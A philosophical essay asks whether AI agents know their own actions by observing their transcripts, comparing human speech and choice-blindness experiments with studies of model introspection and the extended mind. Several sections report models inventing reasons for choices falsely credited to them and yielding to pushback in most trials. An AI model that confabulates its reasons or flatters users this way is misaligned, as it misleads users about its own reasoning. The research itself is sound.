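On the comparator model, the brain uses a copy of each command to the muscles to predict how the movement will look, sound or feel. These predictions are largely automatic and unconscious. The brain compares them with the sensory feedback. If they match, the person experiences the movement as hers. If they don't, she corrects it or attributes it to another cause. *Reality Monitoring and Feedback Control of Speech Production Are Related Through Self-Agency* gives an example from speech. When researchers slightly alter how speakers' voices sound in their headphones, the speakers usually adjust their voices in the opposite direction.

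The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought that people infer which actions are their own. In a passage quoted in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014), he and Betsy Sparrow call this "a form of causal inference", in which people attribute an event to whatever seems to have caused it. This inference can be wrong. People under hypnosis may not feel that they are producing their own movements. Banakou and Slater (2017), in *Embodiment in a virtual body that speaks produces agency over the speaking*, found that people can also feel responsible for the words of a virtual body that seems to be theirs, even when they have said nothing.

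Both accounts aim to explain a feeling of agency, which Anscombe hardly discusses. If people had to consult this feeling to learn what they were doing, they would know their actions by observation, much as if they relied on the tingle in the knee. But a person could have the feeling without relying on it. The virtual body case shows only that the feeling can mislead someone who has not acted at all.

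Vogel and colleagues tested what happens when a person's movement and its result do not match. They showed 80 people pairs of faces for three seconds and then covered the faces. Each person moved a mouse cursor to the face she preferred, and the computer uncovered a face there. On some trials the computer had swapped the faces, and on others it dragged the cursor to the wrong side. People could press a button to say that they preferred the other face.

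| Where the cursor went | Face shown | How often people rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the person steered it | The one she wanted | 1.6% |
| Where the person steered it | The other one | 23% |
| To the wrong side | The other one | 73% |
| To the wrong side | The one she wanted | 59% |

The last row is hard to explain with a simple comparator model. These people got the face they wanted, so their goal and the outcome matched, yet most rejected it, with great confidence. They may have reasoned that if the cursor had gone to the wrong place, the face there couldn't be their choice.

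The second and third rows fit Anscombe's idea better. People were poor at noticing that someone had swapped the result but much better at noticing interference with a movement they were making. They had to watch the cursor to see it go astray, but the screen didn't show where they had been trying to steer it, so they must have known that in some other way.

Small disturbances, however, can go unnoticed. Vogel and colleagues describe an experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod in which people watched the path of their hidden hand on a screen. When the researchers bent the displayed path, people adjusted their movements to keep it on course, apparently without realizing they had. They were like Anscombe's man at the pump handle, who knew little about how his arm was moving.

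A study of skilled typists by Logan and Crump is more awkward for Anscombe. The researchers secretly corrected some of the typists' errors on the screen and added errors to words they had typed correctly. The typists took credit for the corrections and blame for the added errors, but their typing slowed down only after errors they had really made. Some part of what controlled their fingers responded to the actual keystrokes, while their reports followed the screen. Llama showed a similar split between reacting to surprising words and reporting a prefill. This matters if a typist's skill is supposed to explain why she knows what she is typing, because her skill can register an error that she doesn't report.

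### Saying one word and hearing another

The closest human parallel to a model that reads its own output is an experiment in which people said one word while hearing themselves say another (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014, *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*).

The researchers used the Stroop test, in which a person sees the names of colours printed in various colours and has to name the colour of the print. If the word "green" appears in grey, the right answer is "grey". Swedish speakers did 250 trials while hearing their own voices through sound-insulated headphones. The researchers recorded each speaker saying "grön" (green) and "grå" (grey), which sound fairly similar. On four later trials, when the speaker correctly said one of these words, the computer blocked the sound and played the recording of the other. The question "What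 did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

The speakers had plenty of other evidence of what they had said. They could feel their mouths move and hear their voices through their bones, and they had just seen the colour. Yet among 78 speakers, only 32 per cent of the exchanges aroused even a vague suspicion when the recording began within about a fiftieth of a second of the speaker's own word. Speakers detected significantly more exchanges when the timing was worse.

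Speakers didn't detect 91 of the exchanges. In 35 of these, the speaker answered the question with the inserted word. In 15 she corrected herself, for example by saying "I mean grey". In another 27 she gave the word she had really said, but an interview afterwards showed that she thought she was correcting a mistake. The other 14 were unclear. So in 77 of the 91 cases, or 85 per cent, the speaker believed she had said the inserted word. That percentage leaves out the exchanges people detected. Speakers accepted the inserted word in 57 of all 92 well-timed exchanges, or 62 per cent.

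Lind and colleagues conclude that speakers listen to themselves partly to find out what they mean, not just to check that the right words came out. Their paper on the theory behind the experiment contrasts this with the usual view in psychology, that a speaker forms a complete message and then puts it into words. They quote the linguist Per Linell on ordinary conversation, in which "we start speaking without actually knowing precisely what we are going to say". They also draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggests that many half-formed ways of putting something compete until one wins, and that people often learn exactly what they are saying as they say it.

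### Objections to the speech experiment

Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, answer critics who recalculated the detection rate as 73 per cent by including the trials after a person's first detection. Lind and colleagues had left those trials out because someone who has caught one exchange starts listening for others, so the later trials no longer show what people do in ordinary speech. Counting only each person's first exchange avoids the issue and seems to answer the objection. Speakers detected 38 per cent of those exchanges, and half of the ones they detected were badly timed.

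The critics also pointed out that a recording in headphones doesn't sound quite like one's own voice. Perhaps it was merely a distracting sound, and a stranger's voice would have worked equally well. Lind and colleagues readily accept this, saying that speakers will use any voice that is plausible enough in the context. *Rubber voice illusion exposed neural correlates of voice perception and vocal adaptation* gives them some support. People in that study spoke while hearing a stranger say the same thing in time with them, and half felt at least some agency or ownership over the stranger's voice, though the average rating was close to neutral. But the concession weakens the case that the experiment reveals how speakers normally understand themselves. A convincing report from someone else can also make a person doubt what she said, but that doesn't show she normally relies on such reports.

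The third objection is that the Stroop test is unusually demanding, which leaves people less able to monitor their speech. Lind and colleagues reply that the test makes monitoring unusually easy, because each trial has a correct answer and the speaker has just seen it. The reply is fair, but it exposes a more serious problem. The instructions had already fixed what the speakers meant to do, which was to name the colour of the print. The inserted word was always the written word, which is the mistake people are most likely to make in this test. The speakers were mistaken about which word they had said. The experiment therefore shows that hearing can override other evidence about what one has said, but it provides little evidence about whether people learn what they mean by listening.

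Psychologists disagree more generally about how much speakers rely on listening. Willem Levelt held that people check their own speech with the same system they use to understand others, and compared this to listening to someone else talk. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* disputes this kind of theory, while Roelofs (2020), in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, defends it and adds that such checking need not be conscious or deliberate. *Mind what you say* describes an eye-tracking study in which the comprehension system seemed to help people monitor their speech after they had spoken aloud, with no clear sign that it did so before they spoke. Even if Levelt is right, speakers compare what they hear with a message they already intend, so hearing would aid speaking as Anscombe said the eyes aid writing.

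### What this does to Anscombe's claim

A sceptic can use the speech experiment to argue that people know their own words by observation. A speaker can identify the sound of "green" without first judging what she said. When a misleading sound replaced the true one, speakers gave the wrong answer, although their intentions hadn't changed. Together, these two facts are much of what it takes to show that a judgement is based on observation.

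But going by the sound also requires that the speaker would have no answer without it. Lind and colleagues didn't test speakers who couldn't hear themselves, but a person with her ears blocked can usually tell you what she has just said. So the sound can mislead her even if her knowledge doesn't normally depend on it. In the same way, a forged diary entry could persuade her that she spent last Tuesday in Leeds even if she doesn't normally rely on her diary to know where she has been.

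The speakers also look more like Anscombe's man who pressed the wrong button than like people with no idea what they were doing. Those who said "I mean grey" thought they had made the same sort of mistake he did. They knew what they had been trying to say and were wrong only in believing they had failed to say it.

That defence seems to lead to the two-factor view, which Anscombe rejected. If a speaker knows without listening that she means to say "grey", but believes what she hears about whether she said it, her knowledge seems to have two parts. Anscombe could reply that a speaker who isn't being tricked knows that she is saying "grey", and that a trick which destroys this knowledge doesn't turn it into something she gets by listening. This reply is consistent, but the experiment doesn't favour it over the two-factor view. The typists are even harder for Anscombe to explain, because they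 misreported what they had done even though part of their own control of the keys had registered it correctly.

To challenge Anscombe's idea more directly, researchers would have to change a word in free conversation, where no instruction fixes what the speaker means. If the speaker then defended the inserted word as what she had been trying to say, she would have learned her apparent intention from the sound. Lind and colleagues expect people to accept insertions in spontaneous speech, since there is no correct answer to check against, but they haven't shown it. Such a result would still leave intact some of the speaker's knowledge of what she is doing, because she may know that she is apologizing or giving directions even when she is unsure which words she will use.

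### Models told that they preferred the other reply

Wu gave models a version of the face experiment. Fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, each chose the better chatbot reply in 200 pairs and explained why. The next message calmly credited the model with the opposite choice. For example, if the model had picked reply B, the message said, "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made A stronger.

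Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 per cent of trials. The other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent, more often when their first preference had been weak. Models that accepted it could make up reasons as inventively as people do. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first called reply A unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear. Claude Opus 4.1 similarly made up a reason for a word that Lindsey had forced on it.

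Most of these models did far better than the people with the photographs, but the models had an easier task because their choice and reasons were still in the transcript. The experimenter had taken the people's chosen photograph away. People would presumably have objected too if they had kept a signed note of their choice.

Wu therefore repeated the test with each model stating only its choice, without an explanation. Four of the 15 models became significantly more likely to accept the false claim, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six still rejected nearly all the false claims. Wu concludes that some models were only matching the claim against the text of their earlier answer, while others went back to the two replies. The first group behaved much as the transcript argument would lead us to expect. But the shorter transcript still contained the model's choice,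 and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to use it. It may also have taken the message as a request to argue for the other reply, since models yield easily. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the typical model switched in about 91 per cent of trials.

None of these tests can show that a model has any memory of choosing beyond what it can read. A model that rejects the false claim could be relying on the text alone, as Wu suspects. Ruling that out would take an experiment like the swapped caches, which changes the stored states but not the words.

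### An answer the model takes to be its own

People tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, a tendency psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, looked for this bias in language models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received the question again, sometimes with advice from a supposed second model, and gave a final answer. The second prompt showed the model's first answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

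The model changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when the first answer was hidden but in only 13.1 per cent when it was visible. Seeing the answer also made the model more confident in it, although the answer gave it no new information about the city. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size.

| What the model answered about | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
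|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5% changed | 13.1% changed |
| Invented cities, with all their latitudes in the prompt | 33.2% changed | 17.2% changed |
| Real cities, with the first answer credited to another model | 31.3% changed | 33.2% changed |

A good reasoner would do nearly the opposite. Another model's answer is a second opinion and should count for something, while the model's own first answer came from the same network and the same question. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to stay consistent with itself, and note that people show a similar pattern. Zhuang (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that the bias grows when agents believe they control the choice.

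In a further test, the model had to pick the even number out of two, which it could do perfectly. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer in 74.5 per cent of trials, compared with 8.8 per cent when it saw its real first answer. It evidently processed the question again rather than simply copying the earlier answer, but it still left about a quarter of the planted answers in place.

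Gemma treats an answer differently when it takes the answer to be its own. But the answer in the table was always the model's own, and telling the model otherwise in the prompt removed the effect. If the model had some other way of recognizing its answer, that didn't sustain the bias. On the hard questions about cities, Kumaran and colleagues never told the model that it had given the answer it had rejected, which would have been the closest equivalent to handing it the wrong photograph.

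## Whether reading one's own output counts as observation

The third premise of the transcript argument is that a model observes its own actions when it takes in its earlier tokens and its tool outputs. But people often rely on what they have just said or thought without observing it. The premise sounds obvious because we say that the model "reads" its tokens and tool outputs, and a person who reads a page is looking at it.

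### Four marks of observation

Suppose a woman looks out of her window and sees her neighbour mowing his lawn. Four things are true of the way she knows this:

1. Cause: his mowing causes her knowledge of it.
2. Showing: something shows her that he is mowing, namely what she sees, and she goes by it.
3. Onlooker: anyone else at the window could know it equally well from the same view.
4. Authorship: she could be wrong about whose act it is, since the man with the mower may be the neighbour's brother.

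These marks usually occur together, but the cause mark alone can't settle whether something is observation. The position of a bent knee causes a person to know that it is bent, although nothing shows them that it is. Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, points out that mathematical knowledge also responds to facts without drawing on observation. The showing mark is the closest to Anscombe's own idea of going by a separate sign, such as a tingle in the knee.

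| What a person knows | Cause | Showing | Onlooker | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she is writing, as she watches the page | No, on Anscombe's view | No, the page is only an aid | Can read the words but may miss the point | Hardly ever in doubt |
| What she is saying, as she hears herself | Disputed | Disputed | Can hear the words but may miss the point | In doubt only in odd set-ups |
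| What she did ten years ago, from her diary | Yes | Yes | Knows almost as much | Could be wrong |
| What she has proved so far, with the steps in mind | Yes | No | Can't see the steps | Could be wrong, but it hardly matters |

In Kneer's example, someone watching a man tap his foot can't tell whether he is following music or sending a coded message to the tenant below. It is harder to say whether speakers know their own words by observation, because people often accept as their own a word an experimenter played into their headphones, though they would presumably know what they had said with their ears blocked.

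The diary has all four marks. The woman may even have picked up her sister's diary by mistake. A stranger would understand an entry such as "M. cross again" slightly less well than she would, but only because he doesn't know who M. is. If reading the entry makes her remember the day, the diary was just a prompt.

### Burge on memory and on understanding speech

The proof differs from the diary because of what Tyler Burge calls preservative memory. Suppose someone is proving that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. She assumes that it equals p/q in lowest terms, shows that p is even, and a few lines later uses this to show that q is even too, which contradicts her assumption. By then she is relying on memory for the fact that p is even. If she misremembered it as "p is odd", her reasoning would no longer support the conclusion. But "I seem to remember that p is even" is not a line in the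 proof. Memory keeps the earlier line available with whatever support it had when she reached it and, as Burge writes in a passage that Longworth quotes, "makes reasoning possible without contributing to its force".

Memory can also serve as evidence. If someone recalls only that she once proved a result, and trusts it because she is usually careful, she is reasoning from a fact about herself. A colleague who knew her record could reason the same way.

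A model's earlier tokens often seem to work like the line about p. Halfway through its edit command, the renaming agent has written `load_config` and still has to write `read_config`. The agent depends on the tokens so far and would go wrong if someone changed them, but it doesn't first need to infer from the transcript that it is renaming a function. The tokens may only keep an earlier step available. If so, using them is no more observation than remembering that p is even.

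Burge once made a parallel argument about understanding other people. We have to hear or see someone's words to understand them, but he argued that perception sometimes only enables understanding, as memory enables reasoning. On this view, a person's right to rely on her understanding comes from her general capacity to grasp what people say, and perceiving the words merely lets her use that capacity. If this were right, it would seriously weaken the third premise, because taking in even a user's words might not count as observing.

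Burge later withdrew the claim, and Longworth explains what was wrong with it. We may not infer what someone said from the sounds, but perceiving the words could still be part of understanding them. Even if perception were only an enabling condition, understanding gives us knowledge of a particular event, that this person has just said this, and it is hard to see how a capacity could do that without being perceptual.

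Remembering gives a thinker back something she already had, whereas understanding a speaker gives her something new. The difference matters for models because they take in their own tokens through the same channel as a user's, and reading their own tokens can be closer to either. If the network gave "Renaming" nearly all the probability, the token adds little to what the network had already computed. If it gave ten possible secret numbers equal probability, only the token shows which one was sampled.

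Longworth also suggests a way to rescue part of Burge's idea. In one of Anscombe's examples, a doctor tells a patient, "Nurse will take you to the operating theatre." The doctor has decided this rather than predicted it from evidence, and the patient doesn't infer it from the doctor's having said it. Perhaps hearing the doctor lets the patient share the doctor's grounds without adding any, so that the patient too knows of the plan without observation. Longworth thinks this suggestion needs more work. If it succeeded, a model might know without observation what it is doing through its earlier words, even if reading them were a kind of perception. But a hearer can inherit only the knowledge the speaker has, so the model would already have needed such knowledge when it wrote the words.

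### The renaming agent's command and the report it gets back

An agent that reads the line "3 files changed" meets all four marks of observation. The change to the files causes the report, and the report causes the agent's knowledge. The agent had no figure before it received the line, and if the harness had returned "5 files changed", the agent would have said five. The programmer can learn the same thing by reading the same line. The agent could even be wrong about whose act it was, if a formatting program had changed one of the files at the same moment. Anyone who accepts that software can observe should count this as observation.

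It is less clear whether the agent observes the command it has just issued. The agent can quote the command, and if someone replaced it with a command to delete `load_config`, the agent's account of what it was doing would probably change to match. A false report misinforms the agent about the files without changing its task, but a false command also changes the text the agent continues from, so it may change what the agent is trying to do. Something shows a person what she is doing only if a misleading substitute would give her the wrong answer while leaving her intentions unchanged. Similarly, someone who could replace "p is even" with "p is odd" in the prover's head would be interfering with her thinking, not showing her something false.

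Inserted text sometimes seems to settle a model's choice, and at other times the model seems to treat it as a fact about what has happened. When a transcript stated that the model had secretly chosen option 8, the models in Shkolnikov's experiment stuck to option 8. But when researchers inserted a paragraph praising blockbuster games, Claude Opus 4.5 often went back to preferring indie ones. Similarly, if the renaming agent undid an inserted deletion, it would be treating the inserted command as a fact about what had happened, as a writer does when she rereads her page and finds the wrong word. The agent would then have observed the command, whoever wrote it.

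Breaks affect models differently from people. After a night's sleep, a person may need her notes to recover a thought she had in mind the day before. If a programmer comes back after a week and the software gives the same model the complete transcript, the model rebuilds the same cached states, apart from rounding, and nothing in them reflects the week that has passed. The effect on the model depends on how much of the transcript is left. When a harness such as Codex's has shortened it, the agent may find only a note that it renamed `load_config` in three files and still has to run the tests. The agent then has to rely on the note as a person relies on a diary, and another model could use the note equally well. If the note wrongly listed a colleague's edit as the agent's own, the agent might never find out.

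### Whether another model could know as much

People are often said to have privileged access to their own minds, a way of knowing them that nobody else has. If models have it too, the onlooker mark doesn't apply to all their self-knowledge. Researchers have tested whether models have such access by comparing a model's descriptions of itself with another model's descriptions of it.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own hypothetical output. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its output would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". They trained one model on many such facts about itself, trained a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested both on new sets of prompts.

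| Model predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data didn't close the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the second character. This would explain why models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. The advantage also disappeared when models predicted whether hints or challenges such as "Are you sure?" would sway the answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of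 the time.

A model might do better at predicting itself merely because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. They measured the probabilities that each model gave to pairs of sentences or words, then asked each model which of the pair was better. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. This suggests another explanation for Binder and colleagues' result but doesn't refute it, since they had trained their models to predict themselves.

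In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) report privileged access, but their figures also fit the similarity explanation. They trained several models to describe what features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features. Its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, while the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.1. Being similar to the model under study helped more than being larger, but being the same model added nothing on this measure. Lindsey sensibly reads the earlier results as showing that a model has special access to its own learned abstractions, but not that it is aware of its own processing.

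Those contests were about hypothetical outputs and internal features. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, instead had a model write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the temperature had affected the sentence and the sentence had led to the answer.

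Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare a model that infers its sampling temperature from its own output to a patient who wakes up and reads a thermometer, and argue that neither is introspecting. They found that models nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when told to write a factual sentence. A model was no better at judging the temperature behind its own sentence than another model that read the sentence, and neither did better than chance. A model that did get the temperature right by reading its own output would clearly be observing itself.

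In most of the newer experiments, too, a second model does as well as the first when it has the same record. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`. They trained two other models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to look back at a transcript and say whether such a change would have made a difference. Each model's behaviour was as predictable to the other as to itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise found no consistent advantage for a model explaining its own behaviour. The explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself.

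In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) come closest to testing the diary case. They gave models records of their own past behaviour, such as how often they had abandoned correct answers under pressure in various subjects, and asked them to predict how they would behave in other conditions. The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their real behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, working from the same records, reached 0.28. The models also did no better with their own records than with another model's.

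Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, tried something similar with written self-descriptions. On average, a model's description of its own recorded choices didn't help a second model imitate the first, and neither did a description by an outside model. This is weaker evidence, because a description can be accurate without being useful for imitation.

Some results suggest that models do have privileged access. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict it better than explanations by different models did, even when the different models were stronger. Access to private reasoning might explain some of this advantage, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, showed it too. Van Duijn and colleagues call the overall evidence mixed, which seems fair, though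 the newest comparisons mostly count against privileged access.

The answer also depends on what an outside observer can see. In the nine-sentence test by Rubin and colleagues, the fully trained model could usually name the altered sentence, while a reader with only the text could only guess. But a simple classifier applied directly to the activations did better than the model and was right 99.1 per cent of the time. So the model had an advantage over readers of the text, but not over someone who could look inside the network. Its advantage over readers of the text shrank when the researchers made the alteration a few layers higher, where the model was right only 37.7 per cent of the time.

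Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and scored each repetition by a hidden measure of the activations. Because the words stayed the same, an onlooker could not use them to follow changes in the score. To raise the score, a model would have had to change its internal state without changing its words, and none of the four models could do this reliably.

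### Why a tie with the onlooker proves little

Even a clear result in these contests wouldn't settle whether a model observes what it is doing. Anscombe remarks that anyone who saw her would know at once that she was sitting in a chair writing. The onlooker knows this as well as she does, but only he has to look. So if a second model can describe the renaming agent's work from the transcript as well as the agent can, that shows only that the agent could have got its answer by reading.

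Even if a model could read its own output better than any other reader, that wouldn't prove much. A diarist may read her own shorthand better than anyone else can, but she is still reading. Singh and colleagues make the related point that using hidden states isn't enough for introspection, since every computation in a network uses them, including one that judges whether a film review is favourable. They also found that in some earlier tests, classifiers with access only to the input could match the models' supposed reports on their own states.

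The authorship mark is more useful, but it isn't decisive. The renaming agent's claim that the command was its own seems to depend partly on the role label, since editing a model's internal record of that label can make it deny having written a message. This is rather like identifying a diary by the name on the cover. But memory can also be wrong about authorship. A songwriter may remember a tune she heard years ago and believe she made it up, and this doesn't turn her memory into observation.

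That leaves the showing mark. The best argument for the premise is that the agent takes in its command and the line "3 files changed" in the same way and can be fooled about both, so if it observes one, it should observe the other. But this argument is weakened by the fact that a person recalls her own plan and a friend's advice with the same memory, and can be wrong about either, without observing them. The best argument against the premise is that a half-written command is the act so far, which the agent needs in order to continue, rather than evidence of an act going on somewhere else. This argument is incomplete, because a writer's ink is also part of what she is doing, and she can still observe it by reading it over.

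Whether the model observes its own doings therefore depends on how it uses its tokens. It observes them when it treats the text as evidence of what has happened, but not when it merely continues from the text. It treats tool outputs, summaries of earlier work, and a command it rereads to look for a mistake as evidence. An answer to "What are you doing?" is hard to classify because the model may be using the text in both ways. An experimenter could keep the words of the transcript fixed, swap in cached states from a different task, and see which task the agent named. Afendulev and colleagues found that models' reports of where an answer came from followed the cached states in a test of this kind, but nobody in the work described here has tried it with an agent's account of its own action. The third premise is therefore true of tool outputs and summaries but not yet proved for the command the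 agent has just written.

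## Whether the context window is part of the acting system or an external record

When the renaming agent consults the transcript for its edit command, this seems more like remembering if the transcript is part of the agent, and more like opening a notebook if it is not. Someone who wants to reject the third premise of the transcript argument might therefore try to show that the context window is part of the system that acts.

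### What could be doing the acting

The model itself, meaning the function that its architecture and weights define, is a poor candidate for the agent that renamed `load_config`. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects it, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?*, because a model is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different conversations. If the model were the agent, the transcript would clearly be outside it, because the same weights serve many conversations at once and none of them changes the weights.

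A single forward pass is a real event on a real machine, but it yields only the probabilities for one token. If each pass were a separate agent, none of them could rename a function, because that takes many tokens. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that nothing in a chatbot persists through a conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) reports his point that one step may run in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, with only "a textual record of the conversation history" to connect them. He compares this to a doctor who takes over a patient from a colleague and has only the notes to go on. Keeling and Street reply that if the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, she would presumably be psychologically continuous with her. Two running copies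 of the same model are alike in this way.

A third candidate is the running conversation together with its cache. Philosophers call this a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of which machines are used. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* gives Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world, and holds that such virtual things are as real as everyday ones.

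A service may also switch to a different model during a conversation. Chalmers therefore prefers what he calls a thread. In the definition that Congdon quotes in a review of his paper, a thread is a series of instances, each of which receives the previous one's conversational history as its own context. The abstract of Chalmers's talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the result as a quasi-agent, a virtual entity bound to a "conversation-based memory thread". The "quasi" means only that we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires, which he thinks is also true of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map. On this proposal the transcript is more than a record the agent keeps, because passing it on makes the successive instances stages of one agent.

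The largest candidate for the acting system consists of the model, harness, tools and saved files. Of the candidates, it can most plausibly be said to have renamed the function, because the model only wrote a command and the harness ran it.

Barandiaran and Almendros reject the assumption behind this list. They find it hard to say whether "the system" would be the input as the network transforms it, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it processes. On their account, an agent has to produce or sustain itself, have norms that arise from its need to keep going, and be the source of its interactions with the world. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it because without food it would fall apart, and it moves itself. They think a language model fails the first two conditions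 and meets the third only in part, when it can rewrite the context that drives it. They call it a "library-that-talks", which performs tasks in language without purposes of its own.

If they are right, there is no agent that could include the transcript, and the transcript argument's conclusion is true for a reason unrelated to reading. But it isn't obvious that acting requires keeping oneself in existence. Someone who doubts that it does still has to choose among the candidates, and ordinary talk is little help. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) argues that people who say a reply sounds like Claude aren't picking out any technical level, and *The Artificial Self* finds many coherent places to draw the boundary.

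### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument for counting a written record as part of a mind. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street.

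Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her. If we said that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address, we would have to mention the notebook in explaining almost everything he does, which they call "one step too many". They also imagine a twin whose brain is exactly like Otto's but whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, so they conclude that the two men have different beliefs.

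Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's a clear case. The context window has some of them, and the notes an agent saves in files have them to a lesser degree.

| Feature of Otto's notebook | Context window | Notes saved in files |
|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it | Yes, while the text still fits | Only if the agent opens the file whenever it matters |
| He can get the information easily | Yes, through attention | Fairly easily, but only after a tool call |
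| He trusts it automatically | Often for the model's own words, less for other people's | Varies |
| He endorsed the information in the past | Arguable for the model's own words, no for the rest | Arguable if the agent wrote the note |

Automatic trust is a problem because much of the window comes from other people. Most of the models Wu tested almost never accepted the false claim about their own choice, even though it was in their context. Otto, by contrast, is not supposed to doubt anything in his notebook. If any of the window works like his notebook, it is mainly the part the model wrote. A user's message comes from outside when it arrives, but ten messages later the network is using results it stored when it first processed the message, which is closer to remembering being told something.

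Past endorsement is harder to judge, because a random draw selected each of the model's words in the transcript and nobody knows whether a model consciously endorses anything. Clark and Chalmers have doubts about this condition, because a person might pick up a belief subliminally without ever endorsing it.

The case for counting files as part of the agent is weaker than the case for counting the context window, even though files look more like Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers say that if someone often acts without checking his organizer, or answers "I don't know" when the answer is in it, its contents count less clearly as his beliefs. An agent that regularly starts work without opening its notes is in that position. If the harness inserted the notes at the start of every session, the case for them would be about as strong as for any other text in the window.

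### Coupling and constitution

The standard objection to Clark and Chalmers is that coupling isn't constitution. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa press it in "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", a chapter of *The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010). Otto and his notebook constantly affect each other, but it doesn't follow that the notebook is part of his thinking. A spade isn't part of a gardener, even if she never works without it. Clark and Chalmers can answer that they rely on the particular role the notebook plays, not on mere interaction. That is a fair answer, but they must still show that the notebook plays the same role as memory, which their critics deny.

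The transcript might seem more clearly part of the acting system than Otto's notebook is. Clark and Chalmers say that removing one component of a coupled system lowers its competence, as removing part of the brain would. Otto can still walk, chat and want to see the exhibition without his notebook, but a model without any context has no input to compute on, so it can't act at all.

But a system's complete dependence on something doesn't make that thing part of the system either. A mill can't grind without grain, yet the grain isn't part of the mill. The comparison is imperfect, because earlier tokens largely determine what a model does next, and grain doesn't direct a mill in that way. Still, it shows that we can't count the transcript as part of the agent merely because the agent couldn't act without it.

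The cache is a better candidate than the text for being part of the acting system. Beckmann and Butlin gave the open model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the assistant had drifted into a character that claims to be conscious. Without changing any of the words, they edited the cached keys and values at the assistant's own tokens in layers 32 to 47, shifting them by about 15 per cent along the direction that corresponds to an ordinary assistant. Each of the ten times they asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original cache and a "language model" with the edited one. On 12 other questions, a score running from 0 for an ordinary assistant to 9 for the conscious character fell from 5.5 to 2.1 after the edit.

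Beckmann and Butlin describe this experiment as preliminary. If it holds up, the character a model presents depends partly on cached states that someone can alter without changing the text. One would have to change Otto to change what he gets from a notebook entry without changing the entry itself, so the cache seems comparable to something in Otto, and the text to his notebook.

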